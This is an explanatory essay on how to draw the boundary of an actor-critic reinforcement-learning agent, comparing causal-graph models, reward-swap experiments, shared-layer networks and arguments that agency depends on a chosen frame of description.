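Barto, Singh and Chentanez (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, divide a learning agent's environment into external and internal parts. An animal's internal environment contains a critic, in its brain, that produces reward. This critic responds to outside events, such as a pat on the head, and to conditions inside the body, such as blood sugar level. In their diagram, a box marked "organism" encloses the agent and the internal environment, so the critic is inside the animal but outside the agent.

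This critic is the source of the reward R, whereas the critic in the one-step algorithm learns to predict future reward and can be wrong. An animal might have both kinds of critic, with a taste for sugar that evolution fixed and a learned estimate of how much sugar each bush will provide. If we place the taste outside the agent, we still don't know where to place the estimate.

*Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) describes the agent in actor-critic methods as a policy together with a value function, which places the learned critic inside the agent. It treats the body as part of the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the critic "a learned measuring instrument" and denies that it is a second agent. These descriptions are compatible, since an instrument can be part of the device that uses it, as a thermometer can be part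 of a thermostat. But neither description comes with a test that could show it to be wrong.

Placing an agent's boundary where its control ends doesn't provide a satisfactory test here. Neither the actor nor the critic can set the other's parameters to any value at will, so the test places each outside the other.

Statistical independence allows two boundaries. If we know the starting parameters and every state, action and error so far, we can calculate the actor's present parameters, and learning about the critic would tell us nothing more about them. That history is therefore a blanket around the actor alone. If we know the rewards instead of the errors, we can calculate both sets of parameters, so this second history is a blanket around the actor and critic together.

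### Two agents with different utilities

Kenton and colleagues apply their adaptation test to a simpler actor-critic system that makes one decision. The actor's action A affects the state S, which determines the reward R. The critic produces Q, a list with an estimated reward for each action, and Y = Q(A) is the estimate for the action that the actor chose. The actor's utility is Y. The critic's utility is

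W = −(R − Y)²

This is zero when the estimate is correct and negative otherwise. The arrows are A → S → R → W, A → Y and Q → Y → W.

Suppose going left gives a reward of 1, and the critic's estimate for it is 0.8. If the actor goes left, its utility is 0.8 and the critic's is −(1 − 0.8)² = −0.04. If the critic raised its estimate to 1.5, the actor's utility would rise to 1.5, but the critic's would fall to −0.25. The actor's utility increases with the estimate even when a higher estimate is less accurate and so lowers the critic's utility.

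Kenton and colleagues' two algorithms for finding agents label A and Q as decisions, and Y and W as their respective utilities. Since no chain of terminal arrows connects the two pairs, the actor and critic count as separate agents. Neither has the reward as its utility, although the system as a whole seems to pursue reward.

### Christiano's challenge

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used an actor-critic system to question whether causal graphs reliably show what a system is trying to influence. Researchers had proposed that, in a graph with one agent, the agent can have an incentive to control a variable as a means to its goal only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility.

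Kenton and colleagues report a challenge that Christiano made in a private communication in 2019. He said it seems reasonable to treat only the critic as an agent and the actor as ordinary machinery. The only decision is then Q and the only utility is W, and the path between them, Q → Y → W, includes neither the state nor the reward. By the rule, the system isn't trying to influence either. But a robot trained this way will move itself, and anything else it can, into states that bring reward.

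Kenton and colleagues reply that the critic-only graph has the wrong labels. If someone changed Y so that a high estimate from the critic gave a low Y, the actor would learn to choose differently. The actor is therefore making a decision, so a rule for graphs with one agent doesn't apply.

This explains the mistake but doesn't correct it. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) note in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that applying the rule to each agent separately still suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state. The actor's path to its utility is A → Y, which bypasses the state just as the critic's path does. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a graph with several agents needs a new concept of incentive that captures the joint influence of the actor and critic.

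Kenton and colleagues also offer a coarser graph that leaves out Q, Y and W. They say it is accurate but less detailed. It contains one agent, whose action affects the state and whose utility is the reward, so the path is A → S → R. The rule now gives the expected answer, because the state lies on the path and the reward is at its end. It is still unclear why someone may remove the critic to get the right answer when removing the actor's decision gave the wrong one.

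### When one agent can stand for two

Jørgensen and colleagues answer this question with a test for when a simple causal model faithfully represents a detailed one. Suppose we change a mechanism in the detailed model. We can work out the consequences there and translate them into the simple model's terms, or translate the change first and work out its consequences in the simple model. The simple model passes if both routes always give the same probabilities:

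P(τ(V)), given the change y = P(V*), given the change ω(y)

V contains the variables of the detailed model, and V* contains those of the simple model. The function τ translates the values of variables, and ω translates changes made to mechanisms.

Suppose going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0, and someone then swaps the rewards. In the detailed model, the critic's estimates become 0 for left and 1 for right, so the actor goes right and gets a reward of 1. In the one-agent model, the agent goes right because the reward is there. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent graph passes their test in the one-step case, and that its agent chooses the action that gets the most reward. The critic-only graph gives the wrong answer because it leaves out the actor's adaptation, which the one-agent graph includes in the combined effect of both parts.

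The proof justifies modelling the system as one agent, but it does not show that modelling it as two is wrong. It also assumes that the system's parts respond perfectly, so if a real critic's estimates are slightly wrong, a one-agent model may predict the system's behaviour only approximately.

Jørgensen and colleagues measure an approximate fit of this kind in another example, a simulation of five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on how much to pollute. They change the citizens' preferences, then predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent. Their baseline predicts that pollution won't change. The one-agent model's error is 89% smaller than the baseline's when the median vote decides, but 9% larger when a randomly chosen citizen decides. The same people can therefore resemble a single agent closely or hardly at all, depending on how they combine their votes.

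### One mechanism or two decisions

In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary of their paper, Leventov modelled the one-step algorithm itself and concluded that it has one agent. The action is that agent's decision, and the mechanism of the decision includes both π and v̂. In this model, the critic is part of what determines how the agent acts, rather than a second agent or part of the environment.

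Leventov keeps π and v̂ as two separate parts of one mechanism. This fits the one-step algorithm well in one respect, because the algorithm's critic ranks only states and affects later actions through the updates to θ. In Kenton and colleagues' model, the critic's estimates rank the actions, so the critic can be said to advise the actor. But Leventov's two-part mechanism conflicts with Kenton and colleagues' requirement that each ordinary variable have exactly one mechanism variable. Merging the two parts would meet the requirement, but the model could then no longer represent a change to the critic alone.

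Ånestrand models the same algorithm after it has run long enough for its parameters to settle. The model has two decisions, the action and the critic's estimate for the state before that action, and both have the error δ as their utility. The actor's updates favour actions that make δ as high as possible, while the critic's updates bring δ as close to zero as possible. In the worked example, the first reward of 1 produced an error of 1, and the second produced an error of 0.9 because the critic had raised its estimate.

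Ånestrand draws the actor and the critic in different colours, as two agents that share a utility variable. But the grouping rule in Kenton and colleagues' second algorithm assigns decisions that share a utility to the same agent, so it would merge the actor and critic, as it merged the helpful robot with its human. We could keep the actor and critic separate by giving the critic its own utility variable, −δ², but this variable would depend on δ by definition rather than causally.

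Jørgensen and colleagues avoid such duplicates by writing each agent's utility as a function of a variable already in the graph, instead of adding a new variable for each utility. In their example, one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, so both utilities are functions of the number of bicycles. The same approach would give the actor and critic in Ånestrand's model different utilities that depend on one error. The number of agents in the model therefore depends partly on how we write down what each part optimises.

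The answer also depends on what we count as a mechanism. Ånestrand considers a system with two learners and treats the parameters of one as an ordinary variable. The other learner may then settle while those parameters keep changing, in which case only one learner looks like an agent and the other is better described as part of its environment.

### Swapping the rewards

An experiment can distinguish some of these models. In Kenton and colleagues' system, suppose going left gives a reward of 1, going right gives a reward of 0, and the critic's estimates are correct. The actor goes left. The experimenters then swap the rewards.

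If the experimenters hold the critic fixed, its estimates are still 1 for left and 0 for right. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate, so the actor keeps going left and now gets no reward. The critic's utility falls from 0 to −1, but it can't change its estimates.

If the critic relearns, it can correct its estimate for an action only when the actor takes that action. If the actor never went right, the estimate for left would fall to 0, the same as the estimate for right, and the critic would never learn that the reward for right is now 1. If the actor still takes both actions from time to time, the estimates become 0 for left and 1 for right, and the actor switches to right.

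The actor therefore responds to the reward only through the critic. The two-agent graph represents this with mechanism arrows from the reward to the critic and from the critic to the actor, but none directly from the reward to the actor. The critic-only graph treats the actor as machinery that doesn't adapt, so it can't explain why the actor switches. The coarser graph correctly predicts the switch after relearning, but it would also predict one while the critic is frozen. Jørgensen and colleagues' proof doesn't cover that prediction, because it applies only to changes that have a counterpart in the simple model, which has no critic to freeze.

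The one-step algorithm gives a different result. Suppose training has brought the probability of going left to 0.9 and the critic's estimate for the starting state to 0.9. The experimenters freeze the critic, swap the payments and keep the actor's step size at 0.1. If the actor goes left, the reward is 0 and the error is −0.9. If it goes right, the reward is 1 and the error is 0.1. In both cases the probability of going left falls to about 0.898, and over many episodes the actor comes to go right more often than left. The reward is part of the error, so it can change the actor even when the critic is frozen. Ånestrand's graph accordingly has an arrow directly from the mechanism of the reward to the policy.

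If the reward comes a step later, the first choice again behaves as in Kenton and colleagues' model. Suppose going left leads to a blue room and going right leads to a green one. Entering either room gives no reward, but leaving the blue room gives a reward of 1 and leaving the green room gives 0. The critic's estimates are 1 for the blue room, 0 for the green room and 0.9 for the starting state, and there is no discount. For the choice between left and right, the errors are 0 + 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and 0 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. If the experimenters freeze the critic and swap the rewards, these errors stay the same. The program keeps making left more likely, even though going left no longer leads to a reward.

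| Model | Agents | Place of the critic | What the model implies about freezing the critic and swapping the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barto and colleagues | One | In the organism's internal environment | Their critic produces the reward, so it can't stay fixed if the swap changes how reward is produced |
| Kenton and colleagues, detailed graph | Two | A separate agent | The actor doesn't change |
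| Critic-only graph | One | The only agent | The actor doesn't change, but it wouldn't change after relearning either |
| Kenton and colleagues, coarser graph | One | Left out | The model can't represent the freeze |
| Leventov | One | Part of the decision's mechanism | Half of the mechanism stays fixed while the other half can adapt |
| Ånestrand | Two | A second decision, with the same error as its utility | The actor can change, because the reward enters the error directly |

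The experiment rules out the critic-only graph for a system whose actor learns. It doesn't favor either Leventov's model or Ånestrand's, because both authors can accept every number in the worked example. They disagree about whether a part that changes under its own update rule is an agent or a component of one.

### Shared layers

In many neural networks, the actor and critic are no longer fully separate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that some implementations use separate networks, while others have a shared trunk that processes the input and two output heads, one for the actor and one for the critic. The shared design does not fit an older description in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015), which says that actor-critic methods keep the policy in a separate memory structure, independent of the value function.

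Suppose a single number c in the trunk feeds both heads. The critic's estimate is 0.5c, and the actor's preference for left exceeds its preference for right by c. With c = 1, the estimate is 0.5 and the probability of going left is about 0.731. The actor happens to go right and earns a reward of 1, so the error is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the critic's update raises c by

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

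The probability of going left rises to about 0.736, although going right earned the reward. The actor's update would more than cancel this, since it would lower c by about 0.037. But the critic's update has changed the policy without any update to the actor.

When the actor and critic share layers, the reward-swap experiment can be run in more than one way. If the experimenters freeze the critic's head but let the actor's updates change the shared layers, the critic's estimates can still change. If they freeze the shared layers too, they also freeze part of the actor. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose logically independent variables, meaning that no value of one excludes a value of another. Shared layers can break this rule for the mechanisms of the actor and critic, because the network may be unable to compute some combinations of policy and value function.

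The parameters as a whole still have an exact boundary, and they divide exactly into the trunk, the actor's head and the critic's head. But the network does not divide into two agents with every parameter belonging to exactly one of them. An engineer could create such a division by giving each head its own copy of the trunk. The outputs would at first be identical to the original network's, but later updates could make the copies differ, so the result would be a different learning system.

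### A critic thrown away after training

Suppose engineers train a system with separate actor and critic networks, then freeze the actor and delete the critic. The system acts exactly as before, because the actor chooses actions without using the critic's estimates of how good different states are. *Pseudorehearsal in actor-critic agents* (2017) notes that choosing an action takes no further computation if the system stores its policy explicitly.

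The system's boundary is exact as long as we say which period we mean. The critic was part of the system while it was learning, but is not part of the system that now acts. This is confusing only if we look for one boundary that covers both periods.

Under the adaptation test, the frozen actor isn't an agent without its training, and describing it more coarsely doesn't make it one. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything counts as an agent if its utility is constant, because every choice is then equally good. They call an agent non-trivial if its behaviour also differs between some circumstances. They prove that a variable in a coarser model can't be a non-trivial agent if none of the detailed mechanisms behind it responds to anything else. The proof also requires the coarser model to preserve all the differences in what directly affects the variable. The result applies to the frozen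 actor because its mechanism doesn't respond to anything else.

If the critic is deleted while the actor continues to learn, the program could replace the missing estimates with zeros. The error in the single-choice example would then equal the reward. Actions with higher rewards would still become more likely on average, so the actor could adapt to a swap without a critic, though its learning would usually be less steady.

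### A critic that helps to choose actions

A program can also keep its critic and consult it before every action. Suppose the actor proposes both left and right, the critic has an estimate for each, and the program usually carries out the action with the higher estimate but occasionally tries the other. The actor is frozen, but the critic continues to learn.

Deleting this critic would immediately change what the system does. If experimenters swap the rewards, the critic's estimates change and the program goes right instead of left. The actor's proposals and the rule of taking the higher estimate stay the same. That rule follows the estimates much as a hand follows a nerve signal. The reasoning that located a person's action at the nerve therefore locates this system's decision in the critic.

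The labels in Christiano's critic-only graph now fit better, but the graph needs another arrow, from Q to A, because the estimates directly affect the action. The state and the reward then lie on the path Q → A → S → R → W, so the rule about paths no longer excludes an attempt to influence them.

However, it suggests an attempt with the wrong aim. Suppose left always pays 0.5, while right pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. With accurate estimates of 0.5 and 1, the program goes right, and the critic's average squared error is 1. If the critic lowered its estimate for right to 0, the program would go left and the error would be 0. A critic that reduced its error by taking account of its effect on the action would therefore steer the system towards the lower average reward. Ordinary critic updates don't calculate this effect; they move the estimate towards the reward that followed, regardless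 of how that changes the next action.

If the engineers freeze both the actor and the critic, the system stops adapting but still needs the critic to choose between the actor's proposals. The critic's parameters are then part of the policy, just as the actor's are.

### What has to be fixed first

The code determines what every update does, but the boundary becomes exact only once someone has fixed several things:

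- whether "critic" means the source of the reward or a learned estimate
- whether the model has separate variables for the critic and its utility
- whether experimenters may freeze one part while the other learns
- whether the question is about the system during training or in use
- whether to divide up parameters or the functions they compute, if the parts share layers

An engineer who wants to pause the one-step algorithm and resume it later has to save both θ and w, because losing either would change what the system learns next. If she pauses it mid-episode, she also needs I and the current state, which belongs to the environment. If she needs only the finished policy, she can leave out w, unless the actor shares layers with the critic or the program uses the critic before it acts. In those cases she needs some or all of w.

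## Whether the boundary is found or chosen

The boundary of an actor-critic system becomes exact only after someone has made several choices about how to describe the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of a system's agency, not only of its boundary, depends on choices that the system itself does not determine.

### The argument from four conditions

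They take their conditions for agency mainly from *Defining Agency*, a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and count having a goal and adapting to it as two conditions where the original has one. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system has agency only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal.
2. Nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries.
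3. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we use to describe it.
4. Whether it has a goal depends on a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones.
5. Whether it adapts depends on which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.
6. All of these choices are arbitrary.
7. Whether a system has agency is therefore relative to a set of arbitrary choices, which Abel and colleagues call a reference frame.

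A frame in this sense includes more than the choice of variables in a causal model.

**Boundaries.** The example for premise 2 comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick in someone's hand may or may not count as part of what she acts and observes with, depending on what she is doing. But if the answer depends on whether she is feeling her way along a pavement or carrying firewood home, facts about her help settle it. Different boundaries may also pick out different systems. A man weighs 80 kilograms without his coat and 82 with it, but that doesn't make weight a matter of choice. However, this reply doesn't address the other three conditions.

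**Source of action.** When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, we could describe falling as the wall's action, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird that flaps its wings is a better candidate for the source of its own movement. What counts as the source does depend on which variables the model includes, because a model without the ball contains nothing that causes the wall to fall. But that model can't predict when walls will fall, and adding the ball fixes this.

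**Goals.** We can describe a rock as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock. Similarly, we can describe any system as maximising a reward function that gives zero for everything, since any behaviour is optimal for it. Experiments can rule out some goals. For example, if someone moves the cheese, a mouse that wants cheese will behave differently from one that likes the right-hand square. But no experiment rules out the zero function, so we need some principle to exclude it. We could choose to require that a goal help us predict what the system does, which the zero function never does, and this choice is hardly arbitrary.

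**Adaptation.** Whether a thermostat adapts depends on whether any change in its output counts or only a change in its rule. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and that what matters is what it is adaptive to. Zadeh's point seems to weaken premise 5. The thermostat adapts its output to the temperature but does not adapt its rule to the heater. Both statements are true in any frame, and the only choice left is which of them the word "adaptive" should express.

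### From several choices to an arbitrary one

Premise 6 is ambiguous. A choice may be arbitrary in the sense that the system doesn't determine it, or in the stronger sense that no option is better than any other. The examples support the first reading, but the existence of several options doesn't imply the second. Mapmakers can choose among many projections of the globe, but a navigator has a good reason to prefer one that shows a constant compass bearing as a straight line.

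The premises also differ in scope. The claim about sources of action is only that two plausible sets of variables give opposite verdicts in some cases. Those cases show that a verdict can depend on the frame, but not that it always does. For example, a woman who changes her plans when she learns that a bridge is closed might count as an agent in every frame anyone would seriously propose.

Abel and colleagues present their argument as philosophical and leave an exact definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame. One suggestion, drawn from Dennett, is to prefer frames that predict or explain well. If that worked, the choice would no longer be arbitrary in the stronger sense.

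In physics, an object's speed depends on the frame of reference. If a passenger walks forwards at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100, her speed is 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. A rule converts one figure into the other, and observers in both frames agree about whether she reaches the dining car. We can ask whether frames for agency also have conversion rules, and whether anything stays the same in all of them.

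### A thermometer and its blueprint

Kenton and colleagues give an example with something like a conversion rule. A designer's blueprint determines what kind of thermometer a factory makes, and the thermometer determines whether the reading is correct. Three modellers include different variables and then apply the two algorithms for finding agents:

| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correctness of the reading |
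|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Decision | Chance | Utility |
| Thermometer and correctness | Left out | Decision | Utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | Decision | Utility | Left out |

The thermometer is a chance variable, a decision or a utility depending on what else is in the model. If the model includes the temperature scale, the blueprint and the thermometer, changing the scale leads the designer to draw a different blueprint, so the blueprint is the decision. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the same change leads to a different thermometer, so the thermometer is the decision.

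These results are consistent because the thermometer's mechanism variable stands for different things in the two models. In the full model, it stands for how the factory turns a blueprint into an instrument, while in the model without the blueprint, it stands for which thermometers the whole process produces. So one mechanism can respond to the temperature scale while the other doesn't.

Kenton and colleagues also describe how the labels change when a model omits variables. If it omits a utility but includes its direct causes, the algorithms label those causes as utilities. If it omits a decision but includes its direct effects, the algorithms label those effects as decisions. Someone with the full model can therefore work out what a modeller with fewer variables will find. The modeller with fewer variables can't do the reverse, because nothing in a model containing only the thermometer and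 the reading indicates that there was a blueprint.

All three models contain an agent, so the example doesn't support the stronger claim that changing the variables can make an agent appear or disappear. Kenton and colleagues say only that how coarsely we divide the variables may have this effect. MacDermott and colleagues give the claim more support with a mouse that is an agent or not depending on which variables count as mechanisms. But they removed that choice by defining goal-directedness without mechanism variables, which suggests that some frame-dependence comes from the definition used and disappears with a better one.

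### One learner behind two boundaries

Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. We can count the shrinking as the agent's first step or as the environment's last. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that this choice affects the optimal value function, which gives the highest reward an agent can expect from each state.

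In his smallest example there are two states, A and B, which come up equally often, and only one action. The action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. Suppose that the states are two screens and that they look identical after shrinking:

- If the shrinking belongs to the agent, the environment has two states, with optimal values of 1 and 0.
- If the shrinking belongs to the environment, the environment has one state. Its reward is as random as a coin toss, and its optimal value is 0.5.

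The same program is running on the same computer in both cases. The difference nevertheless affects what theorists can prove about it. A standard kind of theorem guarantees that a learner's average reward will be at least

best possible average − 2√(C(ε + ε′))

Here C depends on how thoroughly the data cover the available actions, and is 1 in this example. ε is the error from limited data, which we can take to be 0. ε′ is the mean squared difference between the optimal value function and the closest function the learner can represent. This learner can represent only one function, which always gives 0.5.

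If the shrinking belongs to the environment, ε′ is 0 and the theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If it belongs to the agent, ε′ is

0.5 × (1 − 0.5)² + 0.5 × (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25

and the guarantee falls to 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. That is worthless, since no reward is ever below 0. With only one action available, the true average is 0.5 wherever we draw the boundary.

Jiang fixes this by restating the theorem's assumptions so that they refer to states and actions only through the numbers the learner's functions produce, averaged over data the learner could encounter. The estimate of 0.5 is wrong for each screen but right on average over both, so it counts as valid under either boundary, and the guarantee is 0.5 in both cases.

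The best policy can depend on the boundary too. To adapt another of Jiang's examples, suppose a player goes left or right, enters a red or a green room, and then presses one of two buttons. Button 1 earns a reward of 1 only in the red room, and button 2 earns the same reward only in the green room. Going left leads to the red room 90% of the time, and going right leads there 60% of the time. A player who can see the colour can always win, so she has no reason to prefer either direction. A program whose images lose their colour when they are shrunk should go left and press button 1, which wins 90% of the time. If we count the shrinking as part of the agent, the optimal policy uses the colour, so this program can't follow it. Recordings of the player who sees colour could be useless for teaching the program, because she may go right every time.

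Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's work as evidence that key quantities of an agent depend on the boundary. Optimal values and optimal policies do, because they describe an ideal player, and moving the boundary changes how much that player can see. But moving the boundary doesn't change the program's behaviour, as long as the shrinking and the network stay the same. It also doesn't change the average reward that any fixed policy earns from the start of the game.

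Some boundaries are also plainly worse than others. We can treat any game of chance as deterministic by placing all its future random numbers in the environment's starting state. This is mathematically valid, but the ideal player at this boundary knows every result in advance, so it is a poor standard for judging a gambler.

We can't always find the boundary by experiment, though. To find out whether a reward is random or depends on the screen, we would want to return to the same screen and try again. Jiang proves that without such resets, and with enough possible screens, no algorithm can reliably tell from a limited sample whether a learner's functions include the correct one. But the experimenter has to choose a boundary before running the test, because that choice determines what counts as returning to the same screen. If we copy the computer's entire memory, including its random number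 generator, the same action will always have the same result, but if we only replay the moves that led to the screen, the result may differ.

### Interpretations that have to fit the behaviour

Some researchers accept that agency depends on interpretation and try to limit which interpretations are acceptable. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A device description gives a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent description gives a goal and predicts that the system will usually do what best serves that goal.

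Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so describing the stone as a device is better. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Describing that network as a device would mean listing a huge number of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. By Kenton and colleagues' test, such a network is generally not an agent after training, because its policy no longer adapts. This disagreement is about what an agent is, and both sides could use the same boundary and variables.

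If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Orseau and colleagues apply this to a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, which are the possible goals. A device chooses each move based on its last move and what is in the cell ahead. With four possible last moves and six kinds of cell, a rule has to cover 24 situations with four options in each. That makes 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules before allowing for random errors.

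Suppose that wanting the red balloon gives a series of moves a probability of 0.036, that the other three goals give them a probability of 0, and that the devices together give them a probability of 0.001. Each goal has a weight of a quarter, so the agent description gives the moves a probability of 0.009, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is 90%. If an observer had considered 400 equally weighted goals instead of four, and only the red balloon fitted, that probability would be about 8%.

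The conclusion therefore depends on what the observer was willing to consider, but more evidence can overcome this. If each further move is twice as likely under the goal of reaching the red balloon as under the devices, the second observer reaches 92% after seven more moves. This has a limit if a device can be any computer program, because some programs simulate an agent pursuing the red balloon and predict its moves equally well. The agent description can then be more probable than the device description by at most a fixed factor, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening this effect by giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run.

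Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look inside the system and ask whether its workings are consistent with having beliefs and a goal. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the true state is hidden and the decision maker gets only signals about it. To interpret a machine as solving one, we assign a set of beliefs about the hidden state to each of the machine's internal states. The interpretation has to meet two conditions:

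- When the machine receives an input and changes state, its new beliefs must be the ones that Bayes' rule produces from the old ones.
- Its output must always be the best action given its beliefs.

In their example, the machine's internal state is a number from 0 to 1, which we interpret as the probability that a hidden variable is 1 rather than 2. The machine outputs action 1 when the number is below about 0.119 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0.5. The machine outputs 2, receives input 1 and moves to 0.648. We can check this against the decision problem:

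1. After action 2, the hidden variable becomes 1 with a probability of 0.5 if it was 1 before, and 0.4 if it was 2. On average this is 0.45.
2. Input 1 has a probability of 0.9 if the hidden variable is now 1, and 0.4 if it is 2.
3. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is (0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648.

If the machine had moved to 0.7, this interpretation would have failed. So we choose such an interpretation, and we can get it wrong. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as the machine together with an interpretation that passes.

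A machine can meet the definition even if the beliefs we attribute to it are false. The hidden variable doesn't have to exist outside the interpretation, and the machine never receives the rewards that define its goal. A rock also seems to meet the definition. If we treat it as a machine with one state and one output, its only available action is automatically the best.

Both proposals restrict which goals we can attribute to a system, but neither helps us draw its boundary. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs, and Biehl and Virgo assume that someone has already separated the machine from its surroundings.

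### Boundaries that predict better

A realist about boundaries can appeal to Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns", which argues that a pattern really exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. This test lets us reject some boundaries. Suppose we record the thermometer readings and heater states in two houses for 300 hours, and that draughts make each heater equally likely to be on or off in any hour. If we pair each thermometer with the heater in its own house, one short rule gives us all 600 heater states from the readings. The readings don't help us work out the states of the heater next door, so if we pair them that way, we have to list all 600 states one by one.

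Which pairing is better is a fact we discover about the two houses. But we can't use compression to decide whether the thermostat includes the heater or only the switch, because the same rule predicts both. Dennett also allowed that two people could find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, without either person being mistaken.

In cold weather, the heaters in two neighbouring rooms both run more, so the temperature in one room may correlate with the heater in the other. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, 2026) addresses this problem for reinforcement-learning agents with a method that intervenes on the agent's own actions and uses statistical tests to identify the parts of its state that those actions affect. If we tossed a coin to decide when to switch one heater on or off, we would find that only its own room responded. We don't choose that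 result, but we can run the test only once we know which variables are the agent's actions.

Searching for agents without that information is harder. The forum post *unsupervised agent discovery* describes a program that sorts a simulated world's variables into clusters and checks whether the clusters are nearly independent. When simulated agents shared resources or otherwise interacted, the program soon merged them into one. The post suggests that an effective agent's boundary isn't perfectly tight and that it lies where the agent can have an effective policy for turning inputs into outputs. If so, the strictest statistical boundary may not be the most useful one.

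The realist can also point out that some verdicts are the same in every reasonable frame. Ashby was free to count the sculptor's chisel as part of the man or as part of his material, but no useful description of sculpting would place the chisel in the sculptor and his brain in the environment. Similarly, nobody can say exactly where a mountain ends, but the summit is on it and the next valley is not. A sceptic may reply that calling some frames unreasonable is itself a choice. That is true, but someone who paired each thermometer with the heater next door would keep making bad predictions, whichever frames she called reasonable.

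### Organisms that make their own boundaries

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's first condition is stricter than the version in premise 1. They require a system to define its own individuality, and they take very simple cells as a model. If a cell's membrane tears, the cell repairs it or dies, no matter how anyone describes the cell. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* requires only that a system have a boundary, which an observer can supply.

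The stricter condition gives the realist a boundary that doesn't depend on a describer, but only for some systems. A thermostat doesn't make or repair its case, and engineers maintain the computers on which learning programs run, so neither has a boundary of this kind. It also isn't always clear what an organism's boundary includes. A snail makes its shell and a spider makes its web, and both would do badly without them. To include the shell but exclude the web, we need a further reason, such as that the snail can't leave its shell.

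Organisms also contain other systems that maintain boundaries. A person's body heals its skin, and each of her living cells maintains its own membrane. Both boundaries exist whether or not anyone is interested in them. We choose whether to ask about the person or the cell, but we can then be wrong about where the boundary is. Neither boundary tells us where she begins as someone who decides and acts, because her skin also encloses her heart and liver.

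### A boundary that moves with skill

Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that an agent's boundary, the line between its actions and observations, can also shift as the agent gains control and understanding of its environment. For example, a beginner at the piano tries to play a chord, looks at where her fingers landed and corrects them, so their position is something she observes. After years of practice, she chooses the chord and her fingers go to the right keys, so we could now count their position as part of her action.

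This variation, unlike the frame-dependence in premise 2, comes from a change in the pianist. Two observers who apply the same rule will agree on roughly when the boundary moved, but they still have to adopt the rule, which is a version of the limit of control and so has some of the same problems. If she injured her hand and had to watch her fingers again, the boundary would move back, although the hand would be just as much a part of her body.
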